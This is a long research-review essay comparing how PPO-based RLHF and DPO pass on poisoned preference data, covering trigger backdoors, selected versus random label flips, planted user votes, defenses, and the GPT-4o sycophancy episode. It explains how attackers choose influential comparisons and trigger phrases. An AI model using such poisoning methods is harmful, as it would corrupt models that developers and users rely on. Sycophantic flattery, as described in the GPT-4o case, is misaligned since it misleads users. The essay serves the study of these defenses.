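In the table, the favorable attacks for refugees on HH-RLHF and for Coca-Cola on SHP started at almost the same frequency, with reward models of almost the same strength, but one ended at 99.7% and the other at 6.1%. Something that neither threshold captures must explain the difference. A plausible candidate is how highly the reward model scored the policy's own planted answers relative to the policy's honest ones.

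### The planted answers in the SFT data

The main objection to this view is that SFT had already taught the policies to give the planted answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues never trained a policy with clean SFT data against a poisoned reward model. They infer that such an attack would probably work only if the clean model already mentioned the name often enough. Few models would praise Coca-Cola unprompted in an answer about wrinkles, so most of these attacks would start with a frequency close to zero and have very little to amplify. Sanderson and colleagues found the same dependence under PPO, where poisoning either SFT or the reward model alone did little, but poisoning both worked.

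A seed in the SFT data can be very small, though. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, reinforcement learning with an untampered reward raised the rate of a planted behavior from at most 0.2% after SFT to between 40% and 98% on training prompts, but it did not amplify a weaker seed.

The planted SFT data cannot explain the whole effect in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments. They had a clean reward model re-rank the answers that their poisoned policies had generated. After SFT and after the first round, the clean model picked few answers containing the planted opinion, even though the poisoned model was picking them from the same set. The clean model picked many of them only when most of the answers in the set contained that opinion.

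In these attacks, the SFT data supplied the behavior, and the poisoned comparisons made the reward model select it. The experiment is good evidence that the poisoned reward drove the increase, but it simulates only one selection step. Nobody trained a policy on the clean model's choices, so the experiment does not show whether the planted opinion would have disappeared over three rounds. Based on these results, Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that developers defend against the attack by taking their reward-model data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than their SFT data.

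The reply also narrows the disagreement with Rando and Tramèr. Their policies were likewise trained on planted answers during SFT, but showed no universal backdoor after one epoch of PPO with 4% poisoning. Best-of-32 gives a rare answer 32 chances to appear per prompt in each round and has no KL penalty. One epoch of PPO optimizes much more gently, so the two methods would probably not amplify a rare behavior equally.

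### Longer answers through PPO

Another experiment, in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), avoids the problem of poisoned SFT data. It fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on clean data, then optimized it with PPO against a reward model trained on comparisons with 5% of the labels flipped. The comparisons came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs labeled for harmlessness. The attacker wanted longer answers, which cost more to generate, and so flipped labels to mark the longer answer as preferred. The main experiment used no trigger.

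| | Clean labels | 5% flipped, random choice among suitable pairs | 5% flipped, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length after PPO | 63.1 tokens | 73.5 tokens | 85.6 tokens |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Answers rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The reward model changed little. When trained on clean labels, it scored shorter answers slightly higher, and with selected labels flipped, it favored neither short nor long answers overall. Yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. Rando and Tramèr found the reverse at 4% poisoning, where the reward model changed substantially but the policy did not. Reward-model accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the policy's behavior.

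One likely reason for the contrast is that the targeted behaviors differ. Any language model already writes answers of varying length, so PPO can compare longer and shorter samples from the first step, and a small bias in the scores is enough to change the average length. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request produces very few harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

Length is also a modest target. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favor answers with exclamation marks, the marks appeared at a rate of 76.3% in the poisoned policy's answers and 1.7% in the clean policy's. This is a better example than length of a rare behavior becoming common under PPO without planted SFT answers. However, the 1.7% was measured after clean PPO, and the rate in the SFT model could have been different.

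They also tried a version meant to lengthen answers only to questions containing a common word. The poisoned policy gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of questions with the word and 54.4% of those without it. This reward model changed far more than the one in the main experiment. On questions with the word, it scored the longer answer higher in 64.8% of pairs, up from 32.9%, yet the average length of the policy's answers rose by only 24%.

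Training longer with PPO made the policy more vulnerable, which agrees with the results from Rando and Tramèr's second epoch and from the later rounds of best-of-N. But Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that poisoning the reward model affects reinforcement learning only indirectly, which makes the attack less effective.

### Ordinary feedback in deployed models

Optimizing a reward has spread unwanted behavior in deployed products even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on April 25, 2025, that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

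The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user votes sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and named memory and fresher data as other possible contributors, so the case does not show how much the votes contributed. The votes were ordinary feedback on single answers, and nobody had planted them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes can be planted, but its experiments used DPO and a related method, without a reward model.

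The GPT-4o case does support the idea that a bias in the reward can visibly change a model's behavior. As in the poisoning experiments, the standard checks missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations and its trial with a small number of users both looked good.

Shapira and colleagues tested this mechanism more directly. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimization strengthened whichever behavior scored higher, so it will suppress a bad behavior just as readily when the reward model correctly scores that behavior lower.

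The loop also ran through several generations of OpenAI's models, which kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward also favored answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. As the words became more common during training in answers with the personality prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

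Some of the models' own answers then went into later SFT data, much as selected answers do in repeated best-of-N. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with the creature words. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

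## The case that DPO is easier to poison

The best-known figures in this debate come from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who reported that an attacker can plant a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, whereas PPO requires at least 4%. The 0.5% refers to comparisons that the attacker chose for their influence on training, while the 4% refers to comparisons that Rando and Tramèr picked at random. The eightfold gap therefore does not show how much leaving out the reward model helps an attacker. When Pathmanathan and colleagues picked comparisons at random for both methods, they saw no clear difference.

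Their experiments do support a narrower claim, that DPO is very easy to poison for an attacker who can choose which comparisons to corrupt.

### How they tested DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral AI's Mistral, and Google's Gemma. They copied Rando and Tramèr's attack, using the same harmless-base comparisons and again aiming for a universal backdoor. They trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They set β to 0.1 in most runs and reported results for two to five epochs of DPO.

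GPT-4 rates responses from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal, 3 is an answer that goes along with the request without proper caution, and 5 is full compliance. The poison score uses a clean reward model built on Llama 2 7B, and a score near zero means the trigger has no effect.

The main experiment compared randomly chosen pairs with selected ones. To select pairs, the attacker trains a copy of the model on clean data and uses it to find the pairs likely to influence training most. More elaborate selection methods did not reliably improve on the simplest one.

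### Random and selected pairs

The table gives the results after five epochs. In each cell, the first number is for random pairs and the second for selected pairs.

| Comparisons poisoned | Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Llama 2, poison score | Mistral, poison score | Gemma, poison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 / 2.28 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.08 | – |
| 0.5% | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
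| 1% | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

Selected pairs did more damage than random ones on every model when at least 0.5% of the data was poisoned. With 212 random pairs poisoned, Llama 2's GPT-4 rating was 2.26, about the same as with 0.1% poisoned, so the attack had no visible effect. With 212 selected pairs, the rating was 3.42, almost exactly the 3.43 that random poisoning reached at 4%. This match is the best support for the 0.5% figure.

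Measured by poison score, selecting which comparisons to poison reduced the number an attacker needed by a factor of about four, compared with about eight by the GPT-4 ratings. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, selected pairs had a smaller effect than random pairs did at 4% on all three models, and less than half the effect on Gemma. At 1%, selected pairs roughly matched 4% random poisoning on Llama 2 and Gemma and clearly exceeded it on Mistral.

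The GPT-4 ratings are also noisy. When random poisoning increased from 4% to 5%, Llama 2's rating fell from 3.43 to 2.93 while its poison score rose from 3.02 to 4.26. When two such ratings agree to within 0.01, it is partly by luck.

Pathmanathan and colleagues estimate that random poisoning under DPO requires a rate of around 4% to 5%. However, they tested no rates between 1% and 4%, where most of the increase under random poisoning occurs. Gemma already had a poison score of 1.80 at 1%, so poisoning it may take much less than 4%.

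### What the headline compares

The 4% figure for PPO differs slightly from Rando and Tramèr's results, in which the threshold was 5% after one epoch of PPO and 3% was enough after two. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the PPO requirement as 3–4%, "at least 4%" and 4–5% in different places. The 4% in Rando and Tramèr's introduction refers to the reward model, not the policy.

The exact number matters less than its dependence on training length, which the headline comparison does not hold fixed. The PPO policies had one epoch of training against a reward model, while the DPO result at 0.5% comes from up to five epochs. In a later test of their own, Pathmanathan and colleagues treated two epochs of DPO as the equivalent of one epoch of reward-model training plus one of PPO, because DPO has to learn the reward as well. By that standard, their two-epoch results are the right ones to compare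 with Rando and Tramèr's. These are the poison scores, again with random pairs first and selected pairs second:

| Comparisons poisoned | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.20 / 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.23 / 2.65 |
| 1% | −0.04 / 1.32 | 0.08 / 3.59 | −0.40 / 5.33 |
| 4% | 0.41 / 5.42 | 1.63 / 5.69 | 4.72 / 6.01 |
| 5% | 2.12 / 4.93 | 1.57 / 6.65 | 5.90 / 6.11 |

After two epochs, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the preference pairs had little effect on Llama 2 and none on Mistral. GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers at 2.09 with selected pairs and 1.99 with random ones. Only Gemma was clearly poisoned. The 0.5% figure therefore depends on long training as well as on selection, at least for Llama 2 and Mistral.

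Choosing which pairs to poison is still effective at this training length. With 4% of the data poisoned, Llama 2's poison score was 5.42 with selected pairs and 0.41 with random ones. On Mistral and Gemma, the gap was already wide at 1%. A developer who trains with DPO for only two epochs would still have reason to worry about an attacker who can choose which 1% of the data to poison.

The DPO results with random poisoning on Llama 2 are similar to Rando and Tramèr's results for PPO on the same model. In both cases the backdoor was weak or absent at 4% and visible at 5%. The two groups used different training code, and neither set a numerical cut-off for success, so the close agreement may be a coincidence. But these results give no reason to think that DPO is eight times easier to poison.

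The choice of base model made a bigger difference. With 4% random poisoning and two epochs, Gemma's poison score was 4.72, more than ten times Llama 2's. Rando and Tramèr tested PPO only on Llama 2, which was the most resistant of the three models under DPO at that rate. If Gemma were as easy to poison through PPO as through DPO, the 5% threshold would have been lower for Gemma.

Weaker regularization can also lower the poisoning rate an attack needs. In runs on Llama 2 with 4% and 5% poisoning, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made the attack more effective. A poisoning rate for DPO therefore means little without the β and number of epochs used.

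### The matched test with random pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues directly compared the two methods once, in an appendix to their June 2024 preprint. They poisoned a random 10% of the preference comparisons and trained one model with each method. For PPO, they trained the reward model for one epoch and then the policy for one epoch. For DPO, they trained the policy for two epochs. Both runs used a β of 0.1. A clean reward model scored the answers from both models, and the score distributions were similar.

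The paper reports in its main text that DPO did not show "an additional vulnerability compared to PPO" under random poisoning, and takes this as a sign that RLHF methods in general are robust to it.

The matched test is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because it was run at 10% poisoning. Rando and Tramèr's PPO backdoor was already pronounced at that rate. If DPO needed 2% and PPO needed 5%, both would probably look thoroughly poisoned at 10%. The test therefore rules out a large difference in the damage from heavy poisoning, but it provides little evidence about the smallest amount that works. A matched test at 2%, 3% and 4% would have been much more informative.

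The claim that both methods need around 4% to 5% poisoned data rests instead on comparing the DPO runs that used random pairs with Rando and Tramèr's published PPO results. These results still come from different research groups, but both groups picked the pairs at random.

### One level of learning or two

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that selection works on DPO because DPO is a single supervised step. PPO has two levels of learning, which they think "may make it robust to efficient attacks". This is plausible because an attacker with a cleanly trained DPO model can estimate how much each comparison matters to the policy. Under PPO, the effect of a comparison also depends on what the reward model learns from it and on which answers the policy then generates, both of which are harder to predict.

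Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that choosing the most harmful pairs to poison does not work in PPO. Their evidence comes from Rando and Tramèr, who found that this selection made little difference to the reward model. Rando and Tramèr also tried it in one PPO run with 3% of the data poisoned, and they do not list it among the changes that let a smaller amount of poison succeed.

One selection rule at one poisoning rate is weak evidence for that conclusion. The rule measured how harmful the answers were, not how much a comparison would influence PPO. It also had little room to help, because random pairs already fooled the reward model and the rule ignored the policy. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test a selection method designed for PPO, and they leave finding one to future work. Their results show that selection helps an attacker against DPO, but not that PPO would resist an attacker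 who put in the same effort.

Other work gives some reason to doubt that RLHF's two levels of learning, the reward model and the policy, would blunt the effect of selected flips. In the attack by Wang and colleagues on answer length, selected flips lengthened the PPO-trained policy's answers about twice as much as random flips did. Length is, however, a much easier target than a universal backdoor.

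Reward models are also vulnerable to attackers who select which labels to flip. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on how reward models represent safety, cites an attack by Wu and colleagues that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels. Yang and colleagues proved that in a simplified, log-linear version of DPO, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount that an attacker can calculate in advance, and they showed a similar result for reward models with linear rewards. In these simplified settings, at least, an attacker can plan flips against a reward model in much the same way as against DPO. If PPO offers special protection, it more likely comes from the policy's training than from the reward model.

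### What a selective attacker needs

The 0.5% figure also assumes a more powerful attacker than the annotator in Rando and Tramèr's study. The selective attacker has to see the whole dataset, train a copy of the target model on it, and change both the prompts and the labels of 212 particular comparisons. Someone who edits a public dataset before developers download it could do this, as could an insider at a data supplier, but not an ordinary annotator, who can corrupt only the comparisons they work on.

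Selection also depends on the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, Mistral and Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 of 212 comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance.

They suggest that an attacker could use an open model to choose pairs for a closed one. They measured only the overlap and did not train a model on pairs selected for another, so it is unclear whether this would work. Forty-seven influential pairs may be too few for a backdoor, but some of the other 165 could still be more influential than random pairs, even though they fall outside the top 0.5%. If the target resembles Llama 2 in this respect, an attacker without access to it might do little better than random selection, and would then again need to poison roughly 4% to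 5% of the pairs.

The attacker also needs the trigger to keep the number of poisoned comparisons small. Without one, poisoning 25% of the comparisons with selected pairs did about as much damage to Mistral as poisoning 50% at random. But 25% of this dataset is more than 10,600 comparisons, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical. They conclude that developers should check whether anyone has tampered with the prompts, since the more efficient attack depends on adding a phrase to them.

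Choosing influential pairs may also make them easier to detect. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several standard methods for detecting poisoned data, mostly developed for image classifiers, and most of them failed. One exception was a filter that removed the 10% of comparisons with the lowest loss. On a Mistral model with 5% of the data poisoned, it removed about 60% of the selected pairs but missed most of the random ones. This would probably not stop the attack unless the selected pairs it missed were also the less influential ones. They would still make up about 2% of the filtered dataset, and 1% was enough to poison Mistral heavily.

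A newer defense is also based on the observation that some comparisons influence DPO far more than others. Yang and colleagues propose removing or down-weighting the $K$ comparisons with the highest impact before training, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against. They prove limits on how far the resulting gradient can differ from that of clean DPO, whichever $K$ labels the attacker flips. The defense also removes or discounts influential honest comparisons, and the bounds account for that loss separately from the effect of any flips that survive.

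### How the contrast lost its caveat

The AAAI conference version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), keeps the contrast between 0.5% and 4% in its abstract. It leaves out the sentence about random poisoning, and the matched test appears only in the preprint. The results table still has separate columns for random and selected pairs, so a careful reader can work out that random poisoning at 0.5% had no effect. But someone who reads only the abstract would reasonably conclude that DPO is several times easier to poison under the same attack.

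Later papers have mostly repeated the finding without its details. *SAFER* reports that inserting as little as 0.5% poisoned data into DPO training can embed a backdoor, but does not mention that the attacker had to select the pairs. This omission makes the attack sound easier, but it does not misstate the difference between DPO and PPO, because *SAFER* does not compare them. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on attacks, cite the work only to show that attackers can manipulate preference data, a claim that needs no caveat.

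Sanderson and colleagues go further, writing that Pathmanathan and colleagues "establish that DPO is more vulnerable to such poisoning than PPO", without mentioning the selection or the matched test. Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments do not establish this. Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence, because the poisoned pairs were chosen at random for both methods and DPO was still easier to attack.

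## The case that both methods pass on the same damage

PPO and DPO fit the same Bradley-Terry model to the same labels, and under ideal conditions they lead to the same policy. If some labels are false, both should learn the same wrong preferences, so in theory Sanderson and colleagues should not have found a difference between the two methods. On this view, the differences researchers measure come from training details, such as β or the number of epochs, not from the reward model.

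The closest experimental support is the matched test by Pathmanathan and colleagues, in which poisoning a random 10% of the comparisons did similar damage with both methods. But most of the case is mathematical and rests on assumptions that often don't hold in real training runs.

### Why the same false labels should give the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues showed that an implicit reward can stand in for any Bradley-Terry reward function. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that reward-model RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, training finds the exact optimum at every stage, and the language model can represent the best policy. The theorem holds for any finite set of comparisons, including one with false labels.

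A single flipped label shows how close the two methods are. Let $u$ be the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, measured by the reward model's scores in one method and by the implicit reward in the other. The loss on an honest comparison is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and after a flip it is $-\log\sigma(-u)$. The flip changes the gradient by

$$\nabla\big[-\log\sigma(-u)\big]-\nabla\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big]=\big(\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)\big)\nabla u=\nabla u.$$

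In both methods, the flip adds a push that shrinks the gap favoring the honest answer, and this push does not weaken as the gap changes. Yang and colleagues built their label-flip attack on this identity and also extended the identity beyond log-linear policies. It still holds exactly there, but $\nabla u$ generally changes as the model trains, so an attacker cannot calculate $\nabla u$ once in advance.

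*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) treats attacks on RLHF and DPO as one problem because the two methods share an optimum. The attacker is an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or answers, and who wants to produce a target policy with as few flips as possible. The paper assumes that the reward is a linear function of $n$ fixed features of each answer, and that the attacker can adjust the share of labels favoring each answer continuously instead of one label at a time.

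In this setting, two sets of labels produce the same reward function if their feature-weighted totals match. That gives $n$ equations for $N$ comparisons. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, many sets of labels satisfy the equations, and the attacker can look for the one with the fewest flips. An existing attack can therefore often be reproduced with fewer flips and the same effect.

If Kusaka and colleagues are right to treat the two methods together, an attacker needs the same minimum number of flips for both. But they assume this without testing it. The developer in their model trains a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it. Their analysis extends to DPO only because the two methods have the same optimal policy in theory.

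### Where the assumptions can fail

Exact optimization is especially difficult with triggered attacks, because there may be no finite optimum when every comparison containing the trigger has a false label. Both methods then move toward the same limit, but how far each gets depends on its learning rate, number of epochs and any penalty on large weights. PPO can also fall short because the policy never samples the harmful answer.

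The requirement that both models can represent the same rewards often fails too. Rando and Tramèr trained 13B policies against 7B reward models, and Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11B policy against a 3B one. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what such mismatches do when data are unlimited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
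|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best policy | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO does at least as well |
| Language model cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Equal if the two models have matching limits; otherwise either can win |

"Does well" here means earning a high true reward after subtracting the KL penalty, where the true reward is the function that generated the labels. When labels are poisoned, that function partly reflects what the attacker wants, so the method that does better in the table may also match the attacker's preferences more closely. A small reward model could therefore weaken or strengthen an attack, depending on whether it represents the planted preference or the honest ones less accurately.

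Shi and colleagues also found that the two methods differ when data are limited. They constructed a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model trained to find sparse solutions can reduce it to about $k\log d/n$. A backdoor is a sparse rule in roughly this sense, since it depends on one phrase. If the result carried over to language models, a reward model might learn a trigger from fewer poisoned comparisons than DPO would need. However, this advantage requires a training method designed to find sparse rules, and the ordinary reward-model loss is not designed to do that.

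A limited language model can also make DPO sensitive to which comparisons the dataset contains, even if all the labels are honest. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers and unlimited data in which DPO can raise or lower the expected reward, depending on how often each pair of answers appears. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it in every case. In principle, an attacker could therefore harm a DPO model by adding correctly labeled comparisons that change the mix of pairs, and a check for false labels would not detect this. It is unclear whether the attack would work on a real language model, which has far more than three possible answers.

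Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same set of optima however few answers the comparisons cover, but this set can be large when coverage is poor. If no comparison involves a certain kind of answer, the labels do not determine its reward, and the two methods may treat it differently. PPO may sample such an answer and reinforce it according to whatever score the reward model gives it. DPO never samples it, but may change its probability as a side effect of training on other answers.

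Kusaka and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the dataset's comparisons determine the gap between any two answers to any prompt. This is a strong assumption for a universal backdoor, which is meant to work on subjects the poisoned comparisons did not cover.

One recent paper claims that the equivalence needs yet another condition. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from how the best policy divides its probability between the two answers in a comparison. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by $\Delta$, then

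$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=e^{\Delta/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the reference model strongly disfavors the preferred answer, the ratio on the left can be below 1, and even the best policy will give the rejected answer more often. They conclude that in that case RLHF and DPO optimize different objectives. This would matter for poisoning because a safety-trained reference model strongly disfavors the harmful answers that an attacker marks as preferred.

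The formula is correct, but it does not support that conclusion. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy is flexible enough to fit them, the DPO loss is smallest when the implicit-reward gap equals the true reward gap. The policy then has exactly the ratio in the formula, whether that ratio is above or below 1. Both methods would therefore leave the harmful answer less likely than the refusal. The paper notes that RLHF also favors the rejected answer in this situation. The condition is better understood as a limit on how much a moderate reward gap can change a policy, whether the labels are false or honest.

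### How β alone can create a difference

The shared optimum also requires the same β, and small differences in β can have very large effects. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with a probability of 0.1%, and false labels have raised its reward 2 points above every other answer, the lead that results when 88% of the labels favor it. The best policy multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{2/\beta}$:

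| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 786 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

If researchers ran PPO with a β of 0.3 and DPO with a β of 0.1 on the same poisoned data, and both reached their optimum, the DPO model would almost always give the harmful answer. The PPO model would give it less than half the time. DPO would look much easier to poison only because its β was lower. Swapping the two values would reverse the result.

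A fair comparison has to match the ratio of the reward gap to β. Using the same β is not enough if the researchers rescale the reward model's scores before running PPO, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. The matched test by Pathmanathan and colleagues at least used the same β for both methods. Comparing their other DPO results with Rando and Tramèr's results is less reliable, because Rando and Tramèr adjusted the KL penalty.

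Careful tuning may make the problem worse. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies how much reward each method loses by learning from only $n$ comparisons. It assumes linear rewards and log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a linear function of its features, apart from a normalizing constant. The loss is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy parameters.

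In the 2024 paper's analysis, DPO therefore does poorly with a very small β and best with one around $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, whereas RLHF can set β to zero. A developer who followed this analysis would use different values for the two methods and so expose them differently to poison. With β at zero, nothing would keep the RLHF policy from always giving the highest-scoring answer, even a planted one. The paper does not draw this conclusion about poison, because its theorems assume that all labels come from honest Bradley-Terry preferences and so don't cover corrupted ones.

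### Planted feedback under KTO and DPO

Hillel and colleagues make the most direct experimental claim that the choice of loss does not matter. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the model's answers but cannot write them. The user prompts the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them poisoned.

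Most of their experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons. In one, the attacker wanted the model to describe an invented animal as real. When the researchers asked the trained model to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. The original model chose it 5% of the time. The trained model also chose false financial news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. On open-ended coding tasks, it wrote the insecure code the attacker wanted in 60% of its answers.

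They then repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, using the same prompts and poisoned outputs. They report that the model chose the false statement 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. They call these results comparable to those for KTO and conclude that the vulnerability is not specific to one loss function.

The experiment shows that some planted feedback can get through DPO, but not that DPO passes on as much of it as KTO does. An 11% rate is much closer to the original 5% than to the 51% or 65% under KTO. The paper's wording leaves open whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model, but the effect is far smaller than under KTO in either case. The two methods differ less on open-ended answers about the animal, because KTO also had little effect on those with this amount of data. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned,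 the KTO-trained model gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time.

It provides even less evidence about reward models, because neither KTO nor DPO trains a separate one, and Hillel and colleagues did not test PPO. They attribute the vulnerability to learning relative preferences against a reference policy. If that is correct, PPO with a KL penalty should be vulnerable too, but testing this would require running PPO on the same feedback.

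### A theorem that favors DPO

Nika and colleagues reached a different theoretical conclusion in their 2025 paper on data poisoning. They found that DPO can be harder to poison than reward-model RLHF, especially when the attacker wants a policy very different from the reference model.

They count the comparisons an attacker has to add to reach a target policy. They assume the attacker knows everything about the setting and has complete control over the added comparisons. For any vector in the model's feature space, this attacker can find two answers whose features differ by exactly that vector. A real attacker has to write actual text and could only approximate this.

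As in the 2024 paper, rewards are linear and policies are log-linear. The reward model has a parameter vector $\omega$, and the policy has a parameter vector $\theta$, which equals $\theta_\mu$ in the reference model. Both training losses include a ridge penalty. The reward model's penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$, discourages large parameters, and DPO's penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_\mu\|^2$, discourages large departures from the reference parameters. These penalties are separate from β, and they give the losses a finite optimum even when every label agrees.

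Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the target policy's parameters and $\omega^\dagger$ a reward vector for which that policy is optimal. If there are no clean data, an attack on RLHF needs at most about

$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2}{\xi}$$

comparisons, and an attack on DPO needs about

$$\frac{\lambda\big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2}{\xi}.$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance for missing the target, and $\xi\approx 0.278$, the largest value of $x/(1+e^x)$, limits how much one comparison can contribute. A comparison with a small gap contributes little, and one with a large gap contributes almost nothing more because it already fits the model.

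Clean data change both bounds. With $\bar n$ clean comparisons and one answer per prompt, the upper bound for RLHF rises by $2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|/\xi$, because the attacker may have to overcome the honest labels. For DPO, the lower bound falls by $\bar n$. Dividing the DPO lower bound by the RLHF upper bound gives their main comparison, $\hat n_{\text{DPO}}\ge\kappa_1\,\hat n_{\text{RLHF}}$, with

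$$\kappa_1=\frac{\lambda\big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2-\xi\bar n}{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|}.$$

Nika and colleagues observe that $\kappa_1$ grows with the distance between the target and the reference model. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as this distance increases, because DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model. An attacker who wants a safety-trained model to comply with every harmful request has a distant target, so their conclusion would favor DPO against such an attack.

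### Where the advantage comes from

The distance to the target also affects $\omega^\dagger$, which appears in the denominator of $\kappa_1$. Nika and colleagues' comparison does not account for this, but a simple substitution does. Suppose that the reward model and the policy use the same features, and define

$$v=\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu).$$

Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$. The policy's normalizing constants cancel, so the implicit-reward gap is simply $v\cdot x_i$. The two losses become

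$$\text{reward model:}\quad -\sum_i\log\sigma(\omega\cdot x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2,$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad -\sum_i\log\sigma(v\cdot x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\|v\|^2.$$

The final policy has parameters $\theta_\mu+\omega/\beta$ under RLHF and $\theta_\mu+v/\beta$ under DPO. The only difference between the two problems is therefore the strength of the penalty, which is $1/\beta^2$ times as large for DPO, or 100 times as large when β is 0.1. If a developer instead gave DPO a penalty weight of $\beta^2\lambda$, both methods would produce the same policy from any dataset, clean or poisoned.

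The substitution also shows what happens to $\kappa_1$. Reaching the target requires $\omega^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu)$. If $D$ is the distance $\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|$ and the tolerance is negligible, then

$$\kappa_1=\frac{\lambda D^2-\xi\bar n}{\lambda\beta^2D^2+2\bar n\beta D}.$$

Without clean data, this equals $1/\beta^2$ at every distance. With clean data, it rises with the target's distance and levels off at the same $1/\beta^2$. In this setting, at least, DPO's advantage comes from applying the same $\lambda$ to two sets of parameters on different scales, not from leaving out the reward model. A developer could get the same protection in RLHF by penalizing the reward model's parameters more heavily, but in either method a stronger penalty also makes it harder to learn from honest labels.

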